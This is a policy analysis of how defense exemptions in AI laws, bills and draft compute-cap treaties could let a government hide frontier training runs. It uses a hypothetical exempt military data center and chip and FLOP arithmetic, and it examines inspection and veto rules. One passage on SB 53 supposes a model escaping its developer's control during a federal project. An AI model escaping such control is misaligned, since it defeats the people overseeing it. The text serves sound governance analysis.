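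The committees also devote an annex to the AI company Zhipu and the cyber branch of China's armed forces. Military ties are worth investigating and could give a company's data center a claim to a defense exemption. But the Pentagon also buys AI from private American companies. To show that Zhipu was part of a state-run AGI project, investigators would need evidence that the military set the company's research goals or paid for most of its training.

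Some of the committees' findings are evidence against a secret race. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to developers who copied the outputs of American models. Copying helps developers catch up cheaply, but it is not an obvious way to reach AGI first. The committees also say that Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese open-weight models. That strategy requires giving the models away, although Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best ones.

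China has at least one program that deserves the Manhattan Project comparison, but it is for making chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a secret effort to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuits of advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells such machines. According to Reuters, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It could produce the necessary light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

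Reuters' sources called this China's Manhattan Project, and it resembles the original far more than Genesis does because it is secret, run by the state and focused on a single technical goal. If it succeeds, China will be able to make advanced AI chips without foreign machines, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a Chinese AGI project. Success would also weaken any treaty that relied on tracking chips from a few known factories. But China could want its own chips for many reasons, so the project is weak evidence that it has decided to build AGI.

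### A project without a new laboratory

A government could take control of an existing laboratory instead of founding one, perhaps so gradually that nobody can say exactly when the company became a state project. Norland, the hypothetical treaty member with a defense data center, could do this in stages. Its defense ministry first signs a large contract with a private AI developer. The government then issues priority orders that put the developer first in line for chips, buys a stake that lets it block a sale or a change of strategy, and finally forbids the developer to release its best model abroad. The researchers still work for the same company, but the ministry is now its main customer and can veto its most important decisions.

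The American government has used or prepared most of these tools, though not together and not to build AGI. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or significantly change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors, and exceptions can last no longer than a year. Companies with large defense contracts therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, while those without them have more freedom. The memorandum offers help protecting models from theft only to companies that want it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the arrangement as voluntary for companies and mandatory for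 agencies.

The DX rating that the USCC recommended would be the priority order. As for equity, the government has put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel and holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a say in major decisions. Trump has reportedly discussed taking stakes in AI companies, but by July 2026 he had released no details. A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would go much further by requiring certain AI companies to give half their equity to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. The bill is meant to share AI's profits with the public, but it would also make the government half-owner of several companies that are trying to build AGI, and it would then be very hard to distinguish a private project from a state-run one.

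The clearest recent case of the US government's leverage over an AI company involved export controls, which let it take the company's best products off the market at short notice. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare reported in October. Also in June, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release.

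The Commerce Department's export ban stopped Anthropic from offering models it had already trained, but this did not amount to a state-run AGI project. The department did not choose what Anthropic would train next, pay for the chips or take possession of the weights. An export ban can only forbid things. To direct a project, officials would also have to get researchers to do work they might not want to do, and researchers can resign. The most plausible way for the government to get from blocking models to ordering them is through a contract, which a company's managers might accept under the threat of another ban.

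### Could a secret project already exist?

The evidence since 2025 mostly fits Scher and colleagues' judgment that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist yet, at least for facilities big enough to compete with the leading companies. In the June memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to their own staff, and asked for a plan to build secure AI facilities. Both instructions would be odd if the agencies already had a better model running in a hidden data center. A very closely held project could still exist, since most of the officials who received the memorandum would not know about it.

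The evidence for and against such a project in China is weaker. The House committees received classified briefings, and the public part of their report describes subsidies and copying but no secret AGI laboratory. But the report also has a classified annex, and members of Congress might not be told everything that American spies know. The lithography project shows that China can keep a large technical effort out of the news for years, but a frontier cluster needs far more chips and electricity, so China might not be able to hide one. Solstice, for example, has a planned power supply of 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware.

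The lack of public evidence is also weaker evidence that no such project exists than it was in 2025. The classified annex and the computing plan were both due in September 2026. If officials have since approved a large secure facility for training AI models, they may not have been required to announce it.

American and Chinese intelligence agencies almost certainly already have secret clusters above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, even if neither country has a secret AGI project. The proposal would ban any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because a government could combine many small groups into a large one. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell servers can hold 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents.

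## Do AI laws and draft AI treaties exempt defense?

No limit on AI compute is in force yet. Most of the AI rules that governments have adopted exempt defense, but most of the draft treaties that would limit compute do not. The most likely reason is that governments negotiated the existing rules, while researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts. To take effect, a compute treaty would need the consent of many of the same governments that exempted defense from their other AI rules.

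### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, one of the broadest AI laws, already ties some obligations to training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the company that trained it must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A company that meets these obligations may train as large a model as it likes, so the threshold is not a compute limit.

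Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organization, including private contractors and ministries. It also covers some systems that nobody has put on the EU market. For example, the Act would not apply if an army in the EU sent photographs to a system in another country and used the resulting analysis only for military purposes.

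How far the exemption reaches depends mostly on the word "exclusively". A company that sells the same image-analysis system to an army and a shipping firm must make it comply with the Act, because the system also has a civilian purpose. The army's own use remains exempt. A separate version built for the army alone is also exempt, but it loses the exemption if the army later lends it to a civilian rescue service. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, sets out this approach. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, likewise treats dual-use AI as subject to the Act.

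Frontier language models have many civilian and military uses. The EU AI Act's defense exemption also mentions only AI "systems", while its 10^25 FLOP rule applies to "models". Under the Act, a model is the trained network itself, and a system is a product that contains one, such as a chatbot. A company that sells a model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model, even if its largest customer is a defense ministry.

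A government that trained its own AGI and kept it to itself would hardly need the military exemption. The EU AI Act's duties for models mostly depend on someone putting the model on the EU market, and another part of Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point.

The Act has no procedure for certifying that a system is military. The developer or the ministry makes the first judgment, and a regulator or a court can disagree later. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the European Commission's guidance emphasizes a narrow reading of the exclusions. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary, adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security in practice, and that the exemption fits poorly with earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's top court held that EU privacy law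 still applied when governments ordered telecom companies to hand over data for national security purposes. So a developer or ministry doesn't have the final legal say on whether its system is exempt, but a regulator can't dispute the label on a secret system it doesn't know exists.

### The international texts

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law already governs military matters, but international law has no rules about training AI. The main international texts on AI adopted since the Act also leave out defense.

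The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defense under Article 3. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may join the convention, and the United States has signed it. Countries also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, such as those of an intelligence agency, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention sets no such condition for defense. In practice, each government decides whether its own activities qualify.

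Article 3 also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention contains no compute limit, and because training normally happens before a system is available for use, it would do little to constrain a large training run even without its defense clause.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments on how to govern it. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain. Neither body can bind a government, so this limit exempts no one from a legal duty. But negotiators of a compute treaty would want a shared account of the risks, as climate negotiators have used the reports of the UN's climate panel, and the AI panel's account will leave out military programs.

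Armies still have to obey the laws of war. Modulos also points to NATO's principles for responsible AI and a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which apply to suppliers through contracts and procurement terms. But none of these caps the size of a training run.

### California's federal-contract clause

Under California's SB 53, a contract can have the same effect as a defense exemption. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, but they don't need permission to train models.

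*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Suppose the Pentagon hires a Californian company to train a very large model and forbids it to reveal that the model exists. SB 53 would normally require the company to publish a report on the model by the time it delivered it, because giving a model to someone else to use counts as deployment. The company can't obey both the law and the contract, so the contract prevails.

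If the contract only requires the company to protect classified details, the company can obey both the contract and SB 53 by publishing the report with those details removed. SB 53 allows such redactions for national security, as long as the company explains them as far as secrecy permits and keeps the full version for five years. The size of the exemption therefore depends on how the federal agency writes the contract, and an agency that wanted total secrecy could require it there.

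California's attorney general could sue, and a court would have to decide what "strictly conflicts" means, since the act doesn't define it. The attorney general might struggle to prove much about a classified contract, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The exception also applies to the whole act, so a secrecy clause could override the protections for employees who report dangers if it conflicted with them.

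The definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer's risk assessment would not have to count the deaths that might follow if an American agency lawfully used the developer's model in a cyberattack. The exception is less clear when a model escapes its developer's control during a lawful federal project. If the exception is read broadly, that risk comes from the government's activity and the developer can leave it out, but on a narrower reading the risk comes from the model and the developer must count it.

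If a federal agency trained the model itself, it would not need either exception, because American states generally can't regulate the federal government.

### The bills in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would copy part of this approach into federal law. It is only a discussion draft, dated June 2, by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Under the draft, licensed private organizations would also audit developers and assess how well they manage catastrophic risk.

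Under the draft, an organization counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous year. This presumably exempts small companies, but it could also exempt the government. The Energy Department runs on money from Congress, which is not revenue in the ordinary sense, so the department might not count as a frontier developer however large a model it trained. A large AI company with a Pentagon contract would still count, but a new contractor set up for a single secret project might not in its first year. A section on "federalization" of state laws on AI model development could also displace SB 53, including its contract clause.

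Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could remain in force.

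The three proposals would fit a state-run AGI project poorly, even if their final versions contained no defense exemption. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but an agency might train a model for its own use and never release it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If a company was building AGI for the Pentagon, they would be checking work ordered by another part of the same government. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to a compute limit than the requirements to publish reports are. But the regulator and the Pentagon would both answer to the president, who could decide not to impose a limit on the government's own contractor.

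### A treaty draft that binds the military

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has no exception for the armed forces. Under Article IV, each country promises not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. A government couldn't defend a forbidden run by citing a harmless military purpose, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

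The rules for medium-sized runs would probably cause more arguments with defense ministries. A government planning to train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would have to report the run in advance and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A ministry training a model on intercepted messages would have to let international staff examine them. The draft limits copying of the data and requires a log of who has seen it, and the commentary says some will probably be classified. But the technical body would share information about declared runs with both Washington and Beijing.

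A large military site could reach these thresholds within hours. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, Norland's hypothetical Site K, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10^22 FLOP in less than two minutes and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

The draft doesn't ban models that already exist, but it bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, a limit Site K would reach in about 17 minutes. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and the weights of many were already public. Because the draft restricts training far more than use, an army could go on using an old model to analyze satellite images or write reports.

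A ministry could also adapt the model to its own purposes. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion weights on a further billion tokens of military documents would therefore use about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, well below the level at which a run must be reported. Much ordinary military work would thus need no exemption. A ministry would need one mainly to train large new models or to extensively retrain existing ones.

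The draft would allow some exceptions to the limit, but none specifically for defense. Its examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. A military project could in theory fall into the last category. But the United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions. Norland would have to persuade both that its project was safe, and the United States could not get an exception for its own project if China objected.

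### Chips and inspections under the draft

The draft's hardware rules also cover military sites. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and to submit a register of the chips and their locations, which they would have to update at least every 90 days. The draft defines these clusters by speed, memory and connections, not by owner or purpose, and its examples include "every supercomputer". The Mission and Vision machines planned for Los Alamos would almost certainly qualify, even if scientists used them only to simulate nuclear weapons.

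Article VII contains the closest thing to a defense exemption. It lets the technical body adjust its checks to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say that militaries and intelligence agencies may have large data centers unrelated to AI and may not want them monitored at all, but that the parties would still have to verify that these sites were not doing anything dangerous. They also concede that having different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if countries thought the rules unfair.

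This concession is much smaller than an exemption from inspection. Site K would stay on the register, and its owner would still have to show what the chips were doing. If the technical body decided that its methods could not provide enough assurance, Norland would have to switch the chips off. The concession also applies only to checks on how chips are used, so a ministry that wanted to train a medium-sized model would still face the disclosure rules in Article IV, no matter how secret its data was.

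The agreement's main weakness is its voting rules. The United States and China are the only initial members of the executive council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this lets the United States block a finding that an American military site must shut down, and lets China do the same for a Chinese site. Norland has no such veto. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, also require the council's unanimous agreement, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own secret data center without breaking the agreement.

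Scher and colleagues would probably answer that such a refusal would be very risky. Each superpower's intelligence services would be watching the other country, and each would take a refusal by the other as a sign of guilt. Article XII also lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a suspected superintelligence project, which could include cyberattacks or, as a last resort, air strikes. The council would review these actions, but the party would not need its permission first. Still, the draft gives the two countries most able to build a secret AGI a way to keep inspectors out, though it never uses the word "exemption". The superpowers would probably insist on something like this veto, and both might refuse to join without it.

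In one respect, the draft limits military secrecy much more than California's SB 53 does. It protects people who report secret clusters or forbidden runs, including public officials and contractors, and requires countries to offer them asylum. It also voids any contract term that would stop them from reporting, whereas SB 53 lets a federal contract override state protections. Most governments treat leaking military secrets as a serious crime, so this may be one of the first clauses their negotiators try to delete.

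A country that wanted to build AGI could leave the agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its chip-making equipment. On paper, withdrawal would not provide a lawful route to a state-run AGI project, but the rule could be hard to enforce against a nuclear-armed country.

### The draft from the book's website

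*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty has the same 10^24 FLOP ban, binds governments directly, and varies its checks by a site's importance to national security, but it divides power very differently.

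This draft has a council of 15 countries rather than two. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other ten would go to elected countries. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The inspected country could still object to individual inspectors, which might delay a visit or weaken the team. An exception to the training limit would need a two-thirds majority, and the draft's examples of exceptions are again civilian.

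These voting rules would make a military project harder to hide but possibly easier to get approved. If all 15 members voted, Norland would need ten votes, and the head of the agency would have to judge its project safe. A large alliance might gather those votes even if China or America objected, whereas under Scher and colleagues' rules either superpower can block an exception.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also offers more protection for military secrets. The international agency it proposes would not share information about a declared training run with other countries unless it found a violation. A proposed medium-sized run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. A defense ministry might find it easier to show its work to such an agency than to a rival, though the rival might be less reassured by an agency it did not control.

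### An earlier cap, and an exempt consortium

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap, from 2023, has the most explicit language. It would require each country to prohibit "civilian or military" development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The ban also covers possession and use, so an army would have to give up any existing model above the limit as well as stop training new ones.

But that draft's checks are weak. Countries would report their own large concentrations of hardware, but the draft doesn't define "large", and they would only promise to negotiate over inspections later. A defense ministry could leave a site off the list with little fear of inspection, even though the ban applied to it. So although the draft has no defense exemption, a secret military site might not be much easier to check in the treaty's early years than under a treaty that had one.

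The policy paper behind this treaty suggested an exception for a "Multinational AGI Consortium" that could work above the threshold, but the treaty text doesn't mention it. The consortium would differ from a national defense exemption because other governments could take part and would presumably know what it was building. It would still let one organization lawfully train systems that no one else could, which is why some supporters of a cap object to any exception.

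No government backs any of these drafts. The book's draft includes a warning that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. The drafts are good evidence that someone can write a compute limit that covers the military, but much weaker evidence that a government would sign one.

### The companies' pacing proposals

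The most recent proposals for restraint, from November 2026, do not bind governments either. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. These decisions cover only Anthropic's own work. A pause in general release does not, on its face, rule out supplying a model to selected customers, which might include a government.

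On the same day, as The Next Web reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common capability limits for AI laboratories, like those their colleague Jakub Pachocki has suggested. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Whichever measure is used, someone has to test the model, and a defense ministry could keep a secret model from the testers.

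An agreement among AI laboratories to slow down might also cover a member company's work for the Pentagon. But a government could hire a company that hadn't joined, or train the model on its own chips. The agreement could even make a state-run project more attractive to officials who opposed a slowdown, since the government could continue development while the companies waited.

### Who is exempt, and who decides

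The table leaves out the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, whose treatment of government developers could still change in Congress.

| Text | Status | Who or what is exempt? | From which duties? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | AI systems with exclusively military, defense or national security purposes | All duties for those systems | The developer or user at first, then regulators and courts |
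| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature in 2024 | National defense, and activities that protect national security | The whole convention, with conditions for national security | Each government, in practice |
| UN panel and dialogue | Created in 2025 | Military AI | None, but both bodies leave the subject out | The General Assembly set the scope |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers with conflicting federal contracts; risks from lawful federal activity | Any conflicting duty; the assessment of those risks | The agency and company that write the contract, subject to the courts |
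| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Risks from lawful federal activity; perhaps agencies without revenue | The assessment of those risks; perhaps all developer duties | No special procedure in the definitions |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Researchers' draft | Nobody by name, but sensitive sites may get lighter checks | Some physical inspection | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
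| The book's treaty | Campaigners' draft | Nobody by name, but checks vary with national security sensitivity | Some forms of inspection | An international agency under a 15-member council |
| The 2023 compute-cap treaty | Campaigners' draft | Nobody | None | No exemption to decide on |
| The policy paper behind that treaty | Proposal | A multinational AGI consortium | The compute cap | The countries that set up the consortium, presumably |
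| OpenAI and Anthropic's pacing plans | Company proposals and decisions | Every government, since only companies take part | All of the limits | Each company, for its own work |

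## How could an exemption shelter a frontier training run?

A defense exemption could protect an AGI project without mentioning AGI. Suppose Norland, the hypothetical treaty member, has 500,000 H100-equivalents. Norland declares the 400,000 that its companies own, and its defense ministry has the other 100,000 at Site K. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in all three draft treaties, and does not apply to national defense. Norland's government decides to build an AGI at Site K and classifies the project as defense work.

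A minister can reclassify an existing data center as a defense facility with a signature, without changing anything physical, whereas building a new gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

The chips at Site K then leave the declared stock, which makes it harder to account for chips across the whole country. Inspectors would normally compare the number of chips factories shipped to Norland with the number Norland declared. A gap of 100,000 would be strong evidence of cheating without an exemption, but the exemption gives Norland a lawful explanation, which it can also use if the gap grows to 300,000.

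Inspectors also lose access to the site. Norland may be telling the truth when it says the chips analyze satellite images, but it has no good way to prove this.

Training produces a file of weights, and nothing about the file limits it to military work. The ministry can use the model to plan operations, lend it to the tax office or license it to a company.

### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

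*Article II* of the treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of their top speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one H100 performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

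At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,200 chip-days. A developer can reach that total by running a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time.

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of the limit after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5.5 × 10^22 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 97 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 (Site K) | 7 hours | 3.4 × 10^26 | 340 |

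The estimate of under three hours for Site K, based on Scher and colleagues, corresponds to H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at about half of top speed. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but using it would not let a developer perform more operations under the limit, because every 8-bit operation would count in full under *Article II*.

A cluster of 16 chips would take five years to pass the limit, much longer than the nine months that Epoch AI considers economic for a training run. This helps explain why the drafts leave clusters of that size alone. But 300 chips would pass the limit in a little over three months. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 300 would cost about $9 million, a small purchase for a defense ministry.

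Inspectors have little margin for error. Norland's 400,000 declared chips provide 146 million chip-days a year, and a run at the limit would use 0.02% of them, so under the accounting method that Scher and Thiergart describe, Norland would have to account for more than 99.98% of its declared chip time. That would be very hard even with full cooperation. The exemption makes this accounting almost pointless, because Site K adds 36.5 million chip-days a year that nobody has to explain, enough for about 1,250 runs at the limit.

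### How does Site K compare with the frontier?

A training run can exceed the limit without producing AGI. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which was not an AGI, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times the limit. How far an exempt site could exceed the limit therefore matters more than whether it could exceed it at all.

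In 100 days, Site K would perform about two-thirds as many operations as the largest known training run, Grok 4's, and it would match that run in 146 days. It could repeat GPT-4's run in six days. It could train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in 28 hours.

Some of the best recent models may have needed much less training compute than Grok 4. Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models use no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That figure includes the later stages of training. Site K would need 29 days for a run of that size. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

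These comparisons also leave out any secret models, because the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes only publicly known models. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period will probably become public. That assumption is reasonable for companies with products to sell but weaker for intelligence agencies.

Site K is no longer especially large by American standards. The biggest data center in Epoch AI's current list is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000. Colossus 2 could pass the 10^24 limit in about half an hour. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifteenth as many as Colossus 2.

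Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028. An exemption for one large site would therefore cover a much bigger share of known capacity in China than in the United States, although a large site in either country could carry out a training run hundreds of times above the limit.

### Why is "defense" a weak boundary?

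A military training run may look just like a civilian one. The developer first trains the model on a vast amount of general text. Reinforcement learning later teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant, as Anthropic's Kaplan explains. An army and a software company both want those skills. For example, a model that can find flaws in computer code can help protect a bank's network or attack an enemy's.

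Adapting a finished model to one job takes far less computation than training it in the first place. The further training on military documents described earlier would take about 18 chip-days. The ministry could therefore devote nearly all of a large project's computation to general abilities and decide later how to use them.

AGI is the extreme case, since a government could truthfully describe any AGI project as useful for defense. Requiring an exclusively military purpose, as the EU AI Act does, would exclude projects with civilian customers from the exemption. But inspectors would still have to judge what a government intended to do with a model that did not yet exist, which they can't determine by counting chips and operations.

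A treaty could instead exempt models that are used for specific military tasks, such as processing radar signals, and are too small to be general. This exemption would be much narrower than one for "defense".

### What if contractors do the work?

Companies own most of the largest AI data centers, and the company that owns the chips is often not the one using them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users too. OpenAI rents most of its cloud capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A defense contract with one developer could therefore extend an exemption to data centers owned by several other companies.

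Suppose Norland's ministry hires a developer that rents a tenth of a site the size of Colossus 2. That tenth holds 147,500 H100-equivalents and could pass the limit in under five hours. If the exemption covers only the rented part, inspectors have to know where that part ends. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a facility can divide its capacity among users, so the boundary may exist only in the operator's software. If Norland instead closes the whole site to protect one tenant's secrets, inspectors also can't check the other 1.3 million or more H100-equivalents there.

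The drafters would also have to decide whether to exempt specific chips, a company or a contract. An exemption for specific chips would be the easiest to check, because the chips stay in one place. Exempting a company could cover all of its work, including work for civilian customers. If only the work under a contract were exempt, the same chip might be exempt in the morning and subject to inspection in the afternoon, so inspectors could never fully account for its use.

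### How large could an exempt national project become?

A government that pooled its country's chips could carry out a much larger training run than Site K could. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

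They reached this figure in two ways. At its peak, the Apollo program cost about 0.8% of American GDP, a share that would now be $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that level would buy enough chips for about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. A projection of Nvidia's sales to American companies gave a national stock of 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The supply of chips has grown faster than that projection. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of global computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, which would be about 14.5 million of them. Quarterly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate and the American share holds,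 the country has about 36 million H100-equivalents now and will have about 90 million by the end of 2027. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, 90 million could perform about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, three times the 2025 estimate. This update is rough, partly because the newer totals include chips that Berg and Ho left out, such as Google's.

Power looks like a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho expected. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, and thought the government could supply that much in one place. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts for its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million would need about 23 gigawatts, more than the combined 15.7 gigawatts of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers. Berg and Ho's figure seems to be lower partly because they assumed that chips at 40% utilization draw only 40% of their full power. Newer chips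 will use less energy per operation, but the largest planned site in Epoch AI's power ranking is expected to reach only about 2.3 gigawatts, in 2028.

A single run on all the country's chips would therefore have to connect many distant sites, which developers have not yet shown they can do at frontier scale. A more plausible exempt project would take over one very large site. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At the 16-bit rate used for Site K, Hyperion could perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 25 times the total used to train Grok 4 and 13,000 times the limit. The project would also need time for experiments and trial runs, which Berg and Ho warn can delay a rapid increase in scale.

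The government could overtake the leading companies with less than half of the country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A quarter of American capacity would have been about 18% of the world total.

### Better algorithms make exempt chips more powerful

An exempt stock of chips becomes more useful over time even if the ministry never buys another one. Today, matching Grok 4 in a 100-day run takes about 146,000 H100s, so Site K is too small. If the required computation keeps falling threefold a year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the same capability would take about 49,000 chips after one year, when Site K would be twice as large as necessary. It would take about 16,000 after two years and 600 after five. For the same reason, a fixed cap on exempt chips would become looser every year.

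Algorithms may account for most of the progress in AI. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a tentative estimate of 60% to 80%, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was stronger than GPT-4 but used about a fifth of the computation.

backslashN sees Anthropic's low training figures as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may be already. A defense exemption would break Plan A's assumption on the day it took effect, because it would leave some of the largest clusters unmonitored on purpose.

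The threefold trend might not continue under a treaty. It comes from an industry that can publish its methods and test them at scale, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict both the research and the tests. But if the exemption also covered military research, Norland's ministry could keep looking for better algorithms at Site K after its civilian competitors had stopped.

### The model can leave the site

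A model's weights are a file, so they are easier to move than chips, which are heavy and stay where their owner installs them. According to Scher and colleagues, today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Copying that file uses no training compute, and neither does running the model. If the treaty limits only training, a civilian data center in Norland could run a model from Site K in front of inspectors, who would see only inference, which the treaty allows. A rule like the EU AI Act's, under which civilian use ends the exemption, would apply too late, because the forbidden training run would already be over. The 2023 draft treaty would also ban possessing or using a model trained with more compute than the limit. Inspectors could enforce that only if they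 knew how much compute had gone into the model, and the evidence would be at Site K.

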